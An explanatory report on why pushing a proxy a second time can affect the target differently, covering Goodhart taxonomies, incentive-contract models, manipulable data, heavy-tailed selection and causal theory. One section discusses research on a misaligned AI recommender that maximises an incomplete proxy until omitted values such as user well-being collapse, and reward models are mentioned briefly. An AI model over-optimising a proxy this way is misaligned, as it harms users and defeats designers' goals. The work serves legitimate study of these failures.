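# Goodhart's law when a proxy is pushed more than once

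## Goodhart's law and the question of a second push

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure which tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once people act on the measure. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in a 1975 article on monetary policy in the United Kingdom that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its better-known, broader wording in a 1997 paper on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She took the idea from Keith Hoskin, who had written on the history of accountability a year earlier.

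The two sentences are not equivalent. Goodhart wrote about a relation between two quantities and hedged with "tend to", which the popular version leaves out. A blog post on performance metrics, *trying to do something you probably shouldn't*, argues that the popular version "can't be right", since Goodhart advised on the New Zealand law that set a target for inflation. He would hardly have done so if he had thought that every target spoils its measure. This objection counts against the popular wording but not against the 1975 sentence, because inflation is close to what a central bank wants to control, so the measure and the goal have little room to diverge.

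Both wordings describe a single change, from watching a measure to acting on it. The American psychologist Donald Campbell described a matter of degree in a related saying, Campbell's law: the more people use a social indicator for decisions, the more they corrupt it. But this steady corruption differs from a case where a measure works well the first time somebody acts on it and badly the second time.

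In this report, the proxy, P, is the measured quantity that people act on in place of the goal. The target, V, is what they actually want to change. (The popular wording of the law uses "target" to mean the measure itself.) A push is any deliberate action that changes the proxy, either directly or by rewarding others for changing it.

A household thermometer shows how observing a proxy differs from pushing it. Higher readings go with worse illness, so a parent can judge from the reading how ill a child is. Suppose the parent wants to lower the reading by two degrees. Cold water on the thermometer will do it, but the child stays as ill as before. If the cause is a bacterial infection, an antibiotic will also do it, and the child recovers. The correlation between reading and illness was the same in both cases, and so was the change in the reading, so the parent could not use the correlation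 to predict what would happen to the child if somebody changed the reading.

### The exchange on LessWrong

The question of a second push comes from a short exchange on LessWrong, an online forum for discussions of reasoning and artificial intelligence. The user Taleuntum began by distinguishing two cases in which P and V have been correlated in the past and somebody raises P. If P does not cause V, then V may stay where it was, and Goodhart's law seems insightful. If P does cause V, then V rises too, and bringing up the law seems pedantic, since everyone expects, for example, that a person who lifts heavier weights will get bigger muscles. Taleuntum added that people are quick to see causes, even where there are none, so they find it strange when somebody wants to test the law on two quantities that might be causally linked.

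One reply was that the connection might break if P keeps increasing. Taleuntum accepted this and explained that the usual examples contain only one intervention. Two of these are British monetary policy and the joke about a Soviet nail factory that makes tiny useless nails when the plan is set by number and a few giant ones when it is set by weight. Taleuntum then asked for a real case in which a first push on the proxy raised the target and a second, more extreme one did not, or the reverse. Taleuntum guessed that such cases are rare, doubted whether anyone could say "P causes V" of them, and asked whether that was too narrow an idea of causing.

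The answers offered little evidence. One participant told an openly fictional story about a student who studies more and gets better grades, then studies extremely hard, burns out, and gets worse ones. In a milder version, the student stays up late and remembers less from lack of sleep. Another participant pointed out that weightlifting itself has a point beyond which more weight no longer improves the result. Neither example is a documented case, but they show that Taleuntum's two branches are too few, because more hours of study help at one level and hurt at another.

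Suppose the student goes from 5 to 10 hours a week and the average mark rises from 60 to 70, then goes from 10 to 30 hours and the mark falls to 64. The effect ratio of a push is the change in the target divided by the change in the proxy, ΔV/ΔP. It is +2 marks per hour for the first push and −0.3 for the second. Comparing only the start with the end gives a gain of 4 marks over 25 extra hours, a ratio of +0.16, which hides the reversal. Two pushes that move the proxy in the same direction have diverging effects if they move the target in opposite directions or if only one of them moves it. This definition covers both the student whose marks fall and the weightlifter who stops gaining.

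The participant with the student story also suggested that such cases may be typical of biology, even if they are rare elsewhere, because living things can grow and have limits. This is plausible, but it is a guess, as was Taleuntum's intuition that the cases are rare.

### Four ways for a proxy to fail

The exchange covers only part of what others had already described. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the failures of proxies into four types. It builds on *Goodhart Taxonomy*, which Garrabrant posted on LessWrong in 2017.

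Regressional failure arises because an imperfect proxy is partly noise. A university that admits the applicants with the highest exam scores selects for ability and also for luck on the day. Write P = V + X, where X is noise with mean zero, independent of V, and let both follow normal distributions, with μ as the mean of V. Then the expected target for a given proxy value p is

E[V | P = p] = μ + (p − μ) · σ²_V / (σ²_V + σ²_X).

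If ability and luck vary equally, an applicant who scores 20 points above the mean is, on average, only 10 points above it in ability. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this as the most basic of the four effects, and one that occurs with any inexact measure. In this simple model, ability rises less than the score does, but a higher cut-off still brings in abler students on average. Noise of this sort therefore cannot by itself turn a rise in V into a fall.

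In extremal failure, the proxy moves into a range where its old relation to the target no longer holds. The paper's example is a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds what the gauge can withstand, so a reading at the top of the scale goes with more damage than past readings would suggest. This can happen because the assumed relation was too simple from the start, like a straight line that fits well over a narrow range because the curvature is small there, or because the process itself changes at some threshold. For the threshold case, Manheim and Garrabrant use a model in which the target V equals P + x for values of the proxy P up to a, and P + y above a. If y is smaller than x, the target drops by x − y as the proxy crosses a, even though the two rise together on either side.

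In the causal type, the regulator's own action changes the relation the regulator was relying on. A planner may use a good model of local wind speeds to choose a site for windmills, then build so many that they slow the wind. Manheim and Garrabrant separate cases by what the action affects directly. A teacher who drills general test-taking skill acts on a shared cause of the scores on two different tests, which makes one score a poorer guide to the other. A teacher who alters the grades acts on the proxy alone. An action can also change a link in the causal chain from the target to the proxy, which may raise the proxy and leave the target unchanged. The paper adds that under this type extreme interventions can be less effective than moderate ones, and that further intervention can do harm. This is very close to Taleuntum's question, but the support for it is reasoning from small models, with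 no measured case.

Adversarial failure requires other people with aims of their own. In the standard story, British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, some people bred cobras to collect it, and the country ended up with more snakes. Manheim and Garrabrant treat the history as doubtful but keep it as an illustration.

Taleuntum's first branch matches the causal type in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, in which the correlation between proxy and goal is not causal, so intervening on the proxy may not affect the goal. The student and the weightlifter are extremal cases. The regressional type is missing because nobody in the exchange mentions noise. The adversarial type appears only in the stock examples, since the opening note makes no distinction between raising P directly and rewarding others for raising it. This second omission is more serious because people who work for a reward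 choose how to raise the proxy, and they may choose differently the second time.

### Kinds of second push

Taleuntum asked about a second intervention that is "more extreme". That is one possibility of at least three, and they call for different explanations.

A further push is a second push of the same kind that takes the proxy to a more extreme value, as when the student goes from 10 hours to 30. If the target falls, the level of the proxy alone may explain why. V may rise with P over one range and fall over another, in which case anyone who knew the curve could have predicted the results of both pushes.

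A push by other means moves the same proxy through a different action. The cold water and the antibiotic both lowered the reading by two degrees, so no curve relating illness to the reading can explain why their effects on the illness differed. The explanation must lie in what else each action did.

The remaining possibility is that the same push is applied at the same strength after the system has adapted. In the first month of a cobra bounty, people might well bring in wild snakes, and a year later they might well respond to the same price per snake by farming them.

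In practice these differences occur together. An authority that has exhausted one method usually needs another to go further, and by then the people concerned have had time to learn the rules. A before-and-after comparison of two such pushes cannot show which difference mattered. Finding out requires changing one thing at a time, for instance by raising the dose of a single treatment in one group of patients while another group stays on the old dose over the same period.

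### Diagrams, trials and hazard ratios

A causal diagram shows each variable as a point, with arrows running from causes to their direct effects. For the sick child, arrows run from infection to body temperature to the thermometer reading, and a separate arrow runs from infection to how ill the child is. The reading and the illness are correlated because infection causes both. Setting a variable from outside means erasing the arrows that lead into it and keeping those that lead out. Putting the thermometer in cold water erases the arrow from body temperature to the reading, but the illness doesn't change because no arrow runs to it from the reading.

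The diagram can also include a push, with an arrow or a chain of arrows from it to P. The push may have a side route as well, which is a causal path to V that does not pass through P. The antibiotic works entirely by a side route. It kills the bacteria, and the thermometer reading falls as a result of the cure.

In a randomised trial, chance decides which participants receive the push and which receive a comparison treatment or none. With enough participants, the groups will be much alike in age, wealth, earlier health and even traits nobody thought to record. A later difference in V is then due to the push, within the limits of chance. But the trial tests the push directly and the proxy only indirectly. It can show that a treatment improved both a blood test and survival without showing that patients lived longer because the blood test improved, since the treatment could have improved survival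 by a side route.

Medical trials often count events such as deaths or heart attacks, and investigators commonly summarise them with a hazard ratio, the rate of the event in one group divided by the rate in the other. If the treated group's rate is divided by the other group's, 1 means no difference, 1.25 means the rate is 25% higher with treatment, and 0.80 means it is 20% lower. Because the ratio is relative, 25 deaths a year per 1,000 treated patients against 20 in the other group gives 1.25, and so does 2.5 against 2, although the second treatment would cause a tenth as many extra deaths.

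Investigators usually report the ratio with a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. An interval from 0.95 to 1.60 includes 1, so it remains unclear whether the treatment does harm. This uncertainty matters for any claim about two pushes, because if one trial finds a clear benefit and another finds no clear effect, the two treatments may still act alike. The second trial may have been too small. Evidence that the effects differ has to come from the difference between the two results.

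### What an example would leave open

Taleuntum asked for an example. A good one would show that such cases exist, but not why the effects of the two pushes differ. The cause could be the level of the proxy, a side route that only one push has, or adaptation by the people and organisms under pressure.

If one push on P raised V and another lowered it, it is also unclear whether P causes V. That claim might be false, true only over some range of P, or too vague to be true or false until somebody specifies how P is to change. The answer depends partly on the definition of causation and partly on what two pushes can reveal about the mechanism.

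We don't yet know how common these cases are. One participant guessed that they are rare, and another that they may be typical of living things. We can't settle this by collecting striking examples. We would need to count outcomes across many repeated pushes, including those in which the target followed the proxy both times.

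## Formal models of why a second push can act differently

Economists and computer scientists have built several small models in which a proxy diverges from its target. Few were designed to study a second push, but each has implications for one. A second push can fail because of the level the proxy reaches, the method used, the resources used up, the reactions provoked or the way cases are selected, so the implications differ between models.

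### A curved response

The simplest model is a curve, such as V = 10P − P². Moving the proxy P from 0 to 4 raises V from 0 to 24, and moving P from 4 to 8 lowers V from 24 to 16. Both pushes add 4 to the proxy, but the effect ratio (the change in V per unit of P) is +6 for the first and −2 for the second.

In a curved response like this one, the target depends only on the proxy's level. On this curve, a push from P = a to P = b has an effect ratio of 10 − (a + b), so its sign depends entirely on where the push starts and ends. Starting from P = 4, a push to 5 raises V by 1, a push to 6 leaves V unchanged, and any longer push lowers it. Someone who moves P straight from 4 to 6 sees no change in V and may wrongly conclude that P has no effect.

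How P is changed therefore makes no difference to V. Any action that takes P from 4 to 8 lowers V by 8 units, and any action that returns P to 4 restores them. A target that failed to recover would be evidence against this prediction.

The curve must describe what happens when somebody changes P, and a curve drawn from ordinary records may not do so. Light drinkers long seemed healthier than both heavy drinkers and non-drinkers. Mateusz, in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, a 2025 post from the research group Convergence Analysis, lists the belief that light drinking improves health among causal beliefs that turned out to be wrong. Many teetotallers have a history of alcohol abuse, and once researchers accounted for this, strong evidence for a benefit from light drinking disappeared. An abstainer who took up light drinking because of the old curve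 would have had no good reason to expect better health.

### A proxy made of several components

Now let P = x + y and V = 2x − y. Adding 3 to x raises P by 3 and V by 6. Adding 3 to y also raises P by 3 but lowers V by 3. The effect ratio is +2 through x and −1 through y, at every level of P and whichever push comes first.

Here P has no causal effect on V. It is a tally of x and y, which each affect V through paths that bypass P. If x alone varied in the past, V rose by exactly 2 for every unit of P, so the two were perfectly correlated. Those data could not have shown how y affects V.

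Most real pushes would mix the two. If a share s of the rise in P comes from x, the effect ratio is 3s − 1, so the push raises V if s is more than a third. The mix can change even when the person pushing repeats the same action. Suppose an employer pays workers for P, and x is easier for them to raise than y but cannot rise by more than 3. A reward that adds 3 units of P raises only x, and V rises by 6. A larger reward that adds another 3 units has to raise y, and V falls by 3, so the employer's further push becomes a push by other means.

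The economist George Baker studied this mismatch in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992), which analyses contracts between a principal, who wants a job done, and an agent, who does it. He showed that paying the agent for something other than the principal's own objective does not in general give the best possible incentives, even if the agent is indifferent to risk. A common explanation for weak incentives had been that workers dislike risking their pay, but Baker's result attributes part of the problem to the measure itself.

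Ten years later, Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, described performance measures by the two properties in his title. Risk is random variation in the measure that the agent cannot control. Distortion is the mismatch between what raises the measure and what raises the objective. The example with x and y contains no randomness, so its only problem is distortion, and measuring P more accurately would not help.

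The angle between the directions in which P and V rise fastest measures their mismatch. In the (x, y) plane, these directions are (1, 1) for P and (2, −1) for V, about 72 degrees apart. At 0 degrees, the steepest way to raise P would also be the steepest way to raise V, and at 90 degrees it would leave V unchanged. At 72 degrees, an agent who finds x and y equally hard to raise, and so raises both by the same amount, still adds half a unit of V for each unit of P, much less than the +2 in the records.

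Baker used distortion to explain why measures that look informative get worse once money depends on them. Standardised test scores may be a good guide to learning for years while a school system doesn't use them to reward teachers. Once pay depends on the scores, teachers have a reason to raise them in ways that were rare in the earlier data.

### A limited resource

In the example with x and y, the harm came from something people did more of, but harm can also come from what they stop doing. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) began by asking why employers so often pay fixed wages even where they could measure output and workers would respond to bonuses.

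In their model, an agent divides effort among several tasks. The efforts benefit the principal and produce signals, each a function of the efforts plus normally distributed noise. The wage is a fixed sum plus each signal multiplied by its own rate. The agent chooses efforts to maximise the expected wage minus the personal cost of the effort and a penalty for risk. The penalty is half the coefficient of risk aversion times the variance of the wage.

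For most of their results, Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume that the agent's cost depends only on the total attention given to all tasks. A higher rate of pay for one task then draws some attention away from the others. They showed that a fixed wage, with no reward for measured performance, can be the best contract. More generally, the case for rewarding an activity weakens as performance in competing activities becomes harder to measure.

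Holmstrom and Milgrom's leading example is a proposal to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and skill in speaking and writing to drill the basic skills on the test. Similarly, piece rates in factories may lead workers to produce more at the expense of quality, and if the employer then finds a way to secure quality, the workers may neglect the machines instead. They also mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 passed answers to a statewide test to pupils in her geography classes to improve her own rating. Her case fits the model of several components better, since leaking the answers raises the score without adding to what the pupils know.

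A limit on attention can produce the curve V = 10P − P². Suppose a teacher has 10 hours a week and spends P of them on tested skills and the rest on everything else. Suppose also that each kind of teaching makes the other more valuable, so that V is the product of the two amounts of time, P(10 − P). The first 4 hours of test preparation raise V by 24, but the next 4 lower it by 8 because only 2 hours remain for everything else. The turning point depends on the total time available, which somebody can change. If the teacher had 16 hours, the turning point would move from 5 hours of test preparation to 8, where V would be 64.

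Holmstrom and Milgrom also concluded that employers should put easily measured tasks in one job and hard-to-measure tasks in another. The employer can then reward the first worker strongly without drawing anyone away from the hard-to-measure tasks.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) later modelled when such losses are bound to happen, in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person values all L attributes of the state of the world but tells a machine to maximise a proxy that depends on only some of them. A constraint limits how much of everything can exist at once.

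Their example is a system that recommends online content. The designers care about four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. V is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity take more effort, and well-being is extremely hard to measure. The designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy. In the simulation, V rose at first, levelled off and then fell. The same happened with every other pair of attributes as the proxy.

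For example, suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, which uses up the limit of 100. Then P is 2 and V is 16. If the system raises revenue and engagement to 5 each, the other two must fall to 5, P rises to 10 and V rises to 20. If it then raises them to 7 each, the other two fall to 1, P rises to 14 and V drops back to 16. The effect ratio is +0.5 for the first push and −1 for the second. At the maximum of the proxy, diversity and well-being are at zero and V is about 14.1, below its starting value.

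Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell locate the turning point using sensitivity, which they define as the gain in V from slightly more of an attribute, divided by the extra amount of the constraint it uses. In the example, the sensitivity of an attribute at level s is 1/(2s). At the start it is 1/2 for revenue and 1/14 for diversity, so trading diversity for revenue raises V. The sensitivities become equal when both attributes are at 5, and any further trade lowers V.

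Their main theorem gives a condition for the loss of V to be unlimited. It assumes that V and the constraint both increase with every attribute, and that the optimiser keeps going towards the highest possible proxy value. It also assumes that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. Then every proxy that leaves something out eventually takes V below any given level if and only if, for each level of V, the feasible states at or above that level form a compact set. Loosely, this means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Falling sensitivities meet this condition if they shrink towards zero as attributes grow, V and the constraint are sums of separate terms, and each extra unit of any attribute uses at least some minimum amount of the constraint.

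The theorem is about where optimisation ends, so it does not predict which push will lower V. If revenue and engagement had started at 5 each, the first push would already have lowered it. If the omitted attributes cannot fall very low, the loss may be small. In the example with squares, the loss stops growing once diversity reaches zero, because lowering diversity further would free up no room for revenue.

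Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show how a second push can be made safe. Before each step, the person rebuilds the proxy from the attributes that currently have the highest sensitivities. If the optimiser sacrifices other attributes only as far as the proxy requires, and each step is short enough, V is sure to rise with each step until the attributes in the proxy and the most sensitive one outside it all have the same sensitivity. But the second push then uses a different proxy from the first. Somebody must also know the sensitivities, including those of attributes as hard to measure as community well-being, and check them often enough to keep pace with the optimiser.

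### A system that changes between pushes

So far, the rules connecting actions to the target have stayed the same. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that economic policymakers cannot assume this, because people form expectations about policy and act on them. A relation that economists estimate under one policy may therefore disappear when the government adopts another. Economists call this argument the Lucas critique.

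A textbook case is inflation and employment. Suppose employment rises by half a percentage point for every point by which inflation exceeds what people expected, because firms see higher prices before wages catch up. Inflation has been 2% for years, and everyone expects it to stay there. The authorities raise it to 4%, and employment rises by 1 point. They then raise it to 6%, but by now people expect 6%, so there is no surprise and employment falls back by 1 point. Each push added 2 points of inflation, but the effect ratio was +0.5 for the first and −0.5 for the second.

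If the authorities had gone from 2% to 6% in one step, while people still expected 2%, employment would have risen by 2 points. So this reversal, unlike one caused by a curved response, isn't due to 6% being too high.

Learning about a rule can also spoil the information in a measure. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, examined decisions based on data that people can manipulate. Borrowers open or close accounts to improve their credit scores, and website owners rewrite pages to climb in search results. A designer, such as a bank or a search engine, sees a number P for each person or site and makes a decision equal to βP plus a constant. The weight β is how strongly the decision depends on the data. People respond according to

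P = η + mβγ,

where η is the natural action, what they would have done without any incentive, γ is their gaming ability, and m is how easy the measure is to manipulate. The designer wants decisions that match η.

A naive designer estimates the relation between P and η before anyone has a reason to game, finds a coefficient of 1 and sets the weight β to match. People start gaming, and the estimate goes out of date. The designer re-estimates and changes the weight, and people change their behaviour again. This can continue until the weight matches the coefficient estimated from the data it produces, which Frankel and Kartik illustrate with a value of 0.7. They mainly show that the designer should commit to an even lower weight, perhaps 0.6. The data would then justify a weight of about 0.75, but raising the weight to that level would bring back some of the gaming.

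In one case that fits these numbers, natural actions and gaming ability are independent, natural actions have variance 1, and m² times the variance of gaming ability is 0.875. With the best constant for each weight β, the average squared error of the decisions is (1 − β)² + 0.875β⁴. The error falls from 1 when the designer ignores the data (β = 0) to 0.27 at a weight of 0.6, then rises to 0.30 at 0.7 and 0.88 at 1, so relying too heavily on the data loses most of the benefit of using them.

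The target in this calculation is the accuracy of decisions. If the target were the natural action, neither push would change it, because Frankel and Kartik treat manipulation as pure gaming that doesn't make borrowers more reliable or websites more relevant. They describe the model as deliberately stylised.

The measure becomes less informative because people differ in gaming ability, γ. If everybody had the same γ, everyone's number would rise by the same amount, and the designer could subtract it. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) finds more generally that as the stakes rise, or as the measure becomes easier to manipulate, people's actions reveal more about their gaming ability and less about their natural actions.

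### Selection with a rising threshold

A university that admits the top 10% of applicants by exam score, and later only the top 1%, also pushes a proxy twice, in a sense. The average score of those it admits rises each time, but how their average ability changes depends on the errors in the exam.

In the normal case, with ability and luck varying equally as in the earlier admissions example, the correlation between P and V is 0.71 across all applicants. Among the top 10% by score, average ability is 1.24 standard deviations above the mean, but the correlation is only 0.38. Among the top 1%, average ability is 1.88 standard deviations above the mean and the correlation is 0.30. As selection tightens, the selected group's average ability rises, but the score becomes a less accurate guide to who is best within the group.

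Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extended this result to normal errors that depend on the target. If a is the variance of V, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, then for a high threshold m

E[V | P > m] ≈ m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

If a is larger than b, the fraction is positive and the expected target grows without limit, while the correlation goes to zero. This pattern is called benign.

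The result changes when extreme errors are more common than in a normal distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, compared several kinds of error for a target equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With exponential errors, the average target among the selected rises and then stays level, however high the threshold goes. With power-law errors, whose extreme values are far more common, the average rises, then falls sharply, and finally returns to 0.5, its value without selection.

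The return to 0.5 follows from how candidates get extremely high scores. If errors are normally distributed, a huge error is so improbable that a very high score almost always requires a high V as well. Under a power law, one huge error is enough, and such errors are equally likely for good and bad candidates. The highest scorers are therefore no better on average than candidates drawn at random.

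El-Mhamdi and Hoang use the cases with thicker tails to roughly estimate how far selection can safely go. If P and V have a correlation of 0.9, selecting fewer than about half of the candidates may be counterproductive, and with a correlation of 0.99 the limit is about 14%. Safely selecting the top 1% would take a correlation of 0.99995. In their simulations with log-normal errors, the average target rose, fell and then rose again to a higher level than before, so someone testing three successive thresholds could reach a different conclusion at each. They have not proved that this pattern occurs, and they caution that the numerical results may be unreliable.

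With independent errors, extreme selection does no worse than no selection, but it can do much worse if large errors tend to occur where V is low. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which the expected target falls without limit, although the error has the same average and variance at every value of V. Majka and El-Mhamdi analysed another, in which V cannot go below zero and the expected target falls towards zero in proportion to 1/m^(b−1), where m is the threshold and a larger b means the error has a lighter tail. Doubling a high threshold cuts the expected target to a quarter when b is 3 and to an eighth when b is 4. A lighter tail therefore makes things worse here, the reverse of what happens with independent errors.

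Whether real errors look like this is an open question, since nobody can observe the error without also observing the target. A small simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggests one way such errors might arise. In it, a recommendation algorithm shifts its user's tastes, and the measure used to choose the algorithm underestimates the shift. Across 100,000 randomly drawn settings, the measure and the target had a correlation of 0.8. The setting that did best on the measure scored 986 on the target, while the best available score was 56,539.

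All of these theorems describe selection. When the university raises its threshold, the average changes only because different people are in the group, not because any applicant becomes more or less able. A push can also mean a causal intervention, which changes P for a given person and may change that person's V. Selection can work well even when P has no effect on V, as with exam scores and ability, and it can fail even when P has a strong effect. So we can't infer whether P causes V from a fall in average V after the threshold rises.

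Selection and intervention can occur together. A planner might compare a thousand proposals by their predicted P, which is selection, and then carry out the winner, which is intervention. The theorems concern the selection step. The same distinction applies to reward models in machine learning, where engineers can either pick the highest-scoring output or train a system to produce high-scoring outputs.

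### What the first push teaches

In the typology from Convergence Analysis, Mateusz describes failures like these as mistakes about a causal diagram and distinguishes three kinds. A structural error is a mistake about which variables matter or which arrows connect them. Researchers who developed drugs against the amyloid plaques found in Alzheimer's disease may have made this error, if the plaques are only a symptom. A functional error is a mistake about the shape of a relation between variables. An error of randomness is a mistake about the distribution of the chance elements, such as treating catastrophic accidents as rarer than they are.

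Each kind of mistake can arise at three points. The person may have learned something false, learned something true that later went out of date, or learned something true that their own action then made false. The four types in Garrabrant's taxonomy fit into this scheme. Extremal failure, for example, is a special case of functional error.

The five mechanisms also fit these categories, though some fit more than one. Treating a curved response as a straight line is a functional error. Overlooking y in P = x + y is a structural error, and so is overlooking an attribute that competes for the same resource. When inflation stops surprising people, the authorities' own action has disrupted a relation. Misjudging the tail of an error's distribution is a mistake about randomness.

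For simplicity, though, Mateusz assumes that people learn first and intervene later, and that they learn "only by observation, not experimentation". This assumption leaves out what is distinctive about a second push. The first push was an experiment, so whoever makes the second has already seen V respond. Mateusz expects the ideas to carry over to continuous learning but leaves that for later.

That experience can mislead as badly as a correlation. Someone who has moved P from 0 to 4 on the curve V = 10P − P² has measured an effect ratio of +6. If the ratio held, V would reach 48 at P = 8, but it falls from 24 to 16. Someone who has raised P through x expects the next push to add another 6 units of V, but V falls by 3 if that push goes through y. In the inflation example, the first push gives people the experience that makes the second one fail. An experiment shows what one push did from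 one starting point, and each mechanism limits in a different way how far that result applies to other pushes.

| Mechanism | Predicted pattern | Telltale sign |
|---|---|---|
| Curved response | V rises up to some level of P and falls beyond it | Different methods that reach the same P give the same V, and undoing the push restores V |
| Several components | The effect depends on which component moves, whatever the size or order of the pushes | Equal pushes from the same starting point have different effects |
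| Limited resource | V rises while neglected activities are still plentiful, then falls | Unrewarded activities shrink as P rises, and extra resources move the turning point |
| Changing system | A push works at first, then fades or reverses as people learn | The effect depends on what people expected or how long they have known the rule |
| Selection with a rising threshold | Average V keeps rising with normal errors, but may level off or fall when errors have heavier tails | No individual's V changes, only the membership of the selected group |

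## Whether two pushes can show that the proxy causes the target

Taleuntum doubted that anyone could say "P causes V" if one push on P raised V and a later one did not. Some of that doubt depends on what "causes" means. If the claim requires that raising P always raises V, one reversal refutes it. If it requires only that V depends on P in some way, a reversal may even be evidence for it. Philosophers have defended versions of both views.

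### Dependence and direction

Manipulability theories define a cause as something one could use to change its effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* discusses two modern versions, by the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward. For Woodward, P causes V if at least one possible intervention on P would change V or the probabilities of its values. Pearl writes do(P = p) for setting P from outside to a fixed value p, and says P has an effect on V if two values of p give different distributions of V. Spirtes, in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, gives a similar definition of a direct cause, by which A directly causes B if some pair of manipulations that differ only in the value of A lead to different values of B.

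By these definitions, one intervention on P that changes V is enough to show that P causes V. But Woodward counts a push as an intervention only if it affects V solely through P and is unrelated to V's other causes. Cold water on the thermometer is an intervention on the reading. The antibiotic is not, because it acts on the illness directly, so the child's recovery is no evidence that the reading causes the illness.

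Spirtes adds that whether an action manipulates one variable alone depends on which other variables the analyst has included in the model. In the earlier example, P = x + y and V = 2x − y. If the model contains only P and V, raising x looks like an intervention on P. Once the model also includes x and y, raising x is an intervention on x, and P itself has no effect on V.

A different tradition starts from the idea that causes change the probabilities of their effects, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* describes as the central idea of such theories. Nancy Cartwright and Ellery Eells developed a strict form of it. They divide the population into background contexts, each uniform in every other factor that matters for the effect. A factor C is then a positive cause of E if

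Pr(E | C, G) > Pr(E | not C, G)

in every context G. The philosopher Christopher Hitchcock states the condition more loosely, for a sufficient range of contexts, and identifies the demand for all of them as Eells's.

Dupré, in *Probabilistic Causality*, calls this demand the contextual unanimity thesis and rejects it. Under this thesis, if one person in a million carried a gene that made smoking protect against lung cancer, smoking would no longer count as a positive cause of lung cancer in the population, although nothing would have changed for everybody else. Dupré would instead ask whether the factor raises the probability of the effect in a fair sample. This test allows a few exceptions, but its answer depends on how common they are.

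If V = 10P − P², then P causes V in Woodward's and Pearl's sense, even though pushing P from 4 to 6 leaves V unchanged. The definition requires only that at least one pair of values of P give different values of V.

Eells's condition is harder to apply to a curve because it compares the presence of a factor with its absence, and P has many levels. Having P at 4 rather than 0 raises V in every context, and having it at 8 rather than 4 lowers V in every context. Both claims pass the strict test. The claim that adding 4 to P raises V fails the test if the starting level counts as part of the context, because the addition changes V by +24 when P starts at 0 and by −8 when P starts at 4. Eells would call such a factor mixed, meaning neither positive nor negative.

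So P can cause V even if raising P is not a positive cause of V. Taleuntum's doubt seems to rest on the stricter notion, and the suspicion that this notion was too narrow was reasonable. Neither notion helps much in planning a second push, because mere dependence has no sign and unanimity is probably rare. A claim that specifies the range and the method, such as "going from 5 to 10 hours of study a week raises marks", is more useful.

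A target that does not move at all is also hard to interpret. Extra study might add 5 marks by increasing knowledge and subtract 5 by reducing sleep. *Metaphysics of Causation*, a short book on the main philosophical theories, distinguishes total causes from contributing causes. Hours of study would be a contributing cause of the marks through both knowledge and sleep, but not a total cause.

### A value that can be reached in two ways

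Both kinds of theory work best when setting P to a given value is one definite action. Spirtes and Scheines (2004), in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, point out that accounts of ideal interventions assume the way a variable is set makes no difference, when it often does. A manipulation is ambiguous if different ways of setting a variable to the same value have different consequences.

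Their example is a hypothetical population in which total cholesterol is the sum of HDL cholesterol, which prevents heart disease, and LDL cholesterol, which causes it. The probability of a high HDL level is 0.2, the probability of a high LDL level is 0.4, and the two are independent. The population shares below follow from these probabilities.

| HDL | LDL | Total cholesterol | Share of population | Probability of heart disease |
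|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 48% | 0.4 |
| High | Low | Medium | 12% | 0.1 |
| Low | High | Medium | 32% | 0.8 |
| High | High | High | 8% | 0.3 |

Weighting each probability by its share gives a population rate of 0.484. Suppose a doctor wants to set everyone's total cholesterol to medium. A drug that does this by producing high HDL and low LDL cuts the rate to 0.1, while a drug that produces low HDL and high LDL raises it to 0.8. The effect of medium cholesterol could therefore be a large benefit or a large harm, depending on the drug.

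A randomised trial of either drug would not reveal that the result depends on the method used to change cholesterol. With 1,000 people in each group, investigators testing the beneficial drug would expect about 100 cases of heart disease, against 484 in the comparison group. They could report with great statistical confidence that medium cholesterol prevents heart disease. Investigators testing the other drug would expect about 800 cases and could report the opposite with equal confidence. Spirtes and Scheines consider it misleading to report one such number alone. They would rather give the whole range from 0.1 to 0.8, weight the possibilities by prior probabilities, or answer "can't tell".

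Ordinary records would mislead in another way. They would show rates of 0.4, 0.61 and 0.3 for low, medium and high cholesterol, which looks like a curved response with the greatest danger in the middle. The middle rate is 0.61 because most people who already have medium cholesterol have high LDL. A doctor who trusted the curve would advise every patient at the medium level to lower their cholesterol. If a patient was at that level because of high HDL and lowered the total by losing HDL, their probability would rise from 0.1 to 0.4.

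Ambiguity about how a proxy is pushed does no harm if the different methods have the same effect on the target. In a second version of the example, heart disease depends only on total cholesterol, with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8 at the low, medium and high levels. How somebody reaches the medium level then doesn't affect their risk of heart disease. It still affects their risk of Disease 1, which depends on HDL alone. The same push on a proxy can therefore have a definite effect on one target and an indefinite effect on another.

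Data can sometimes distinguish the two versions even when nobody knows that HDL and LDL exist. Disease 1 occurs in 90% of people with high HDL and 20% of people with low HDL, so it is a rough sign of the hidden component. In the original version, among people with medium cholesterol, heart disease occurs in about 36% of those with Disease 1 and 77% of those without it. In the version where only the total matters, the figure is 30% in both groups. This check requires a measured variable related to the components. Spirtes and Scheines had no general method for such cases and left open whether a practical one exists.

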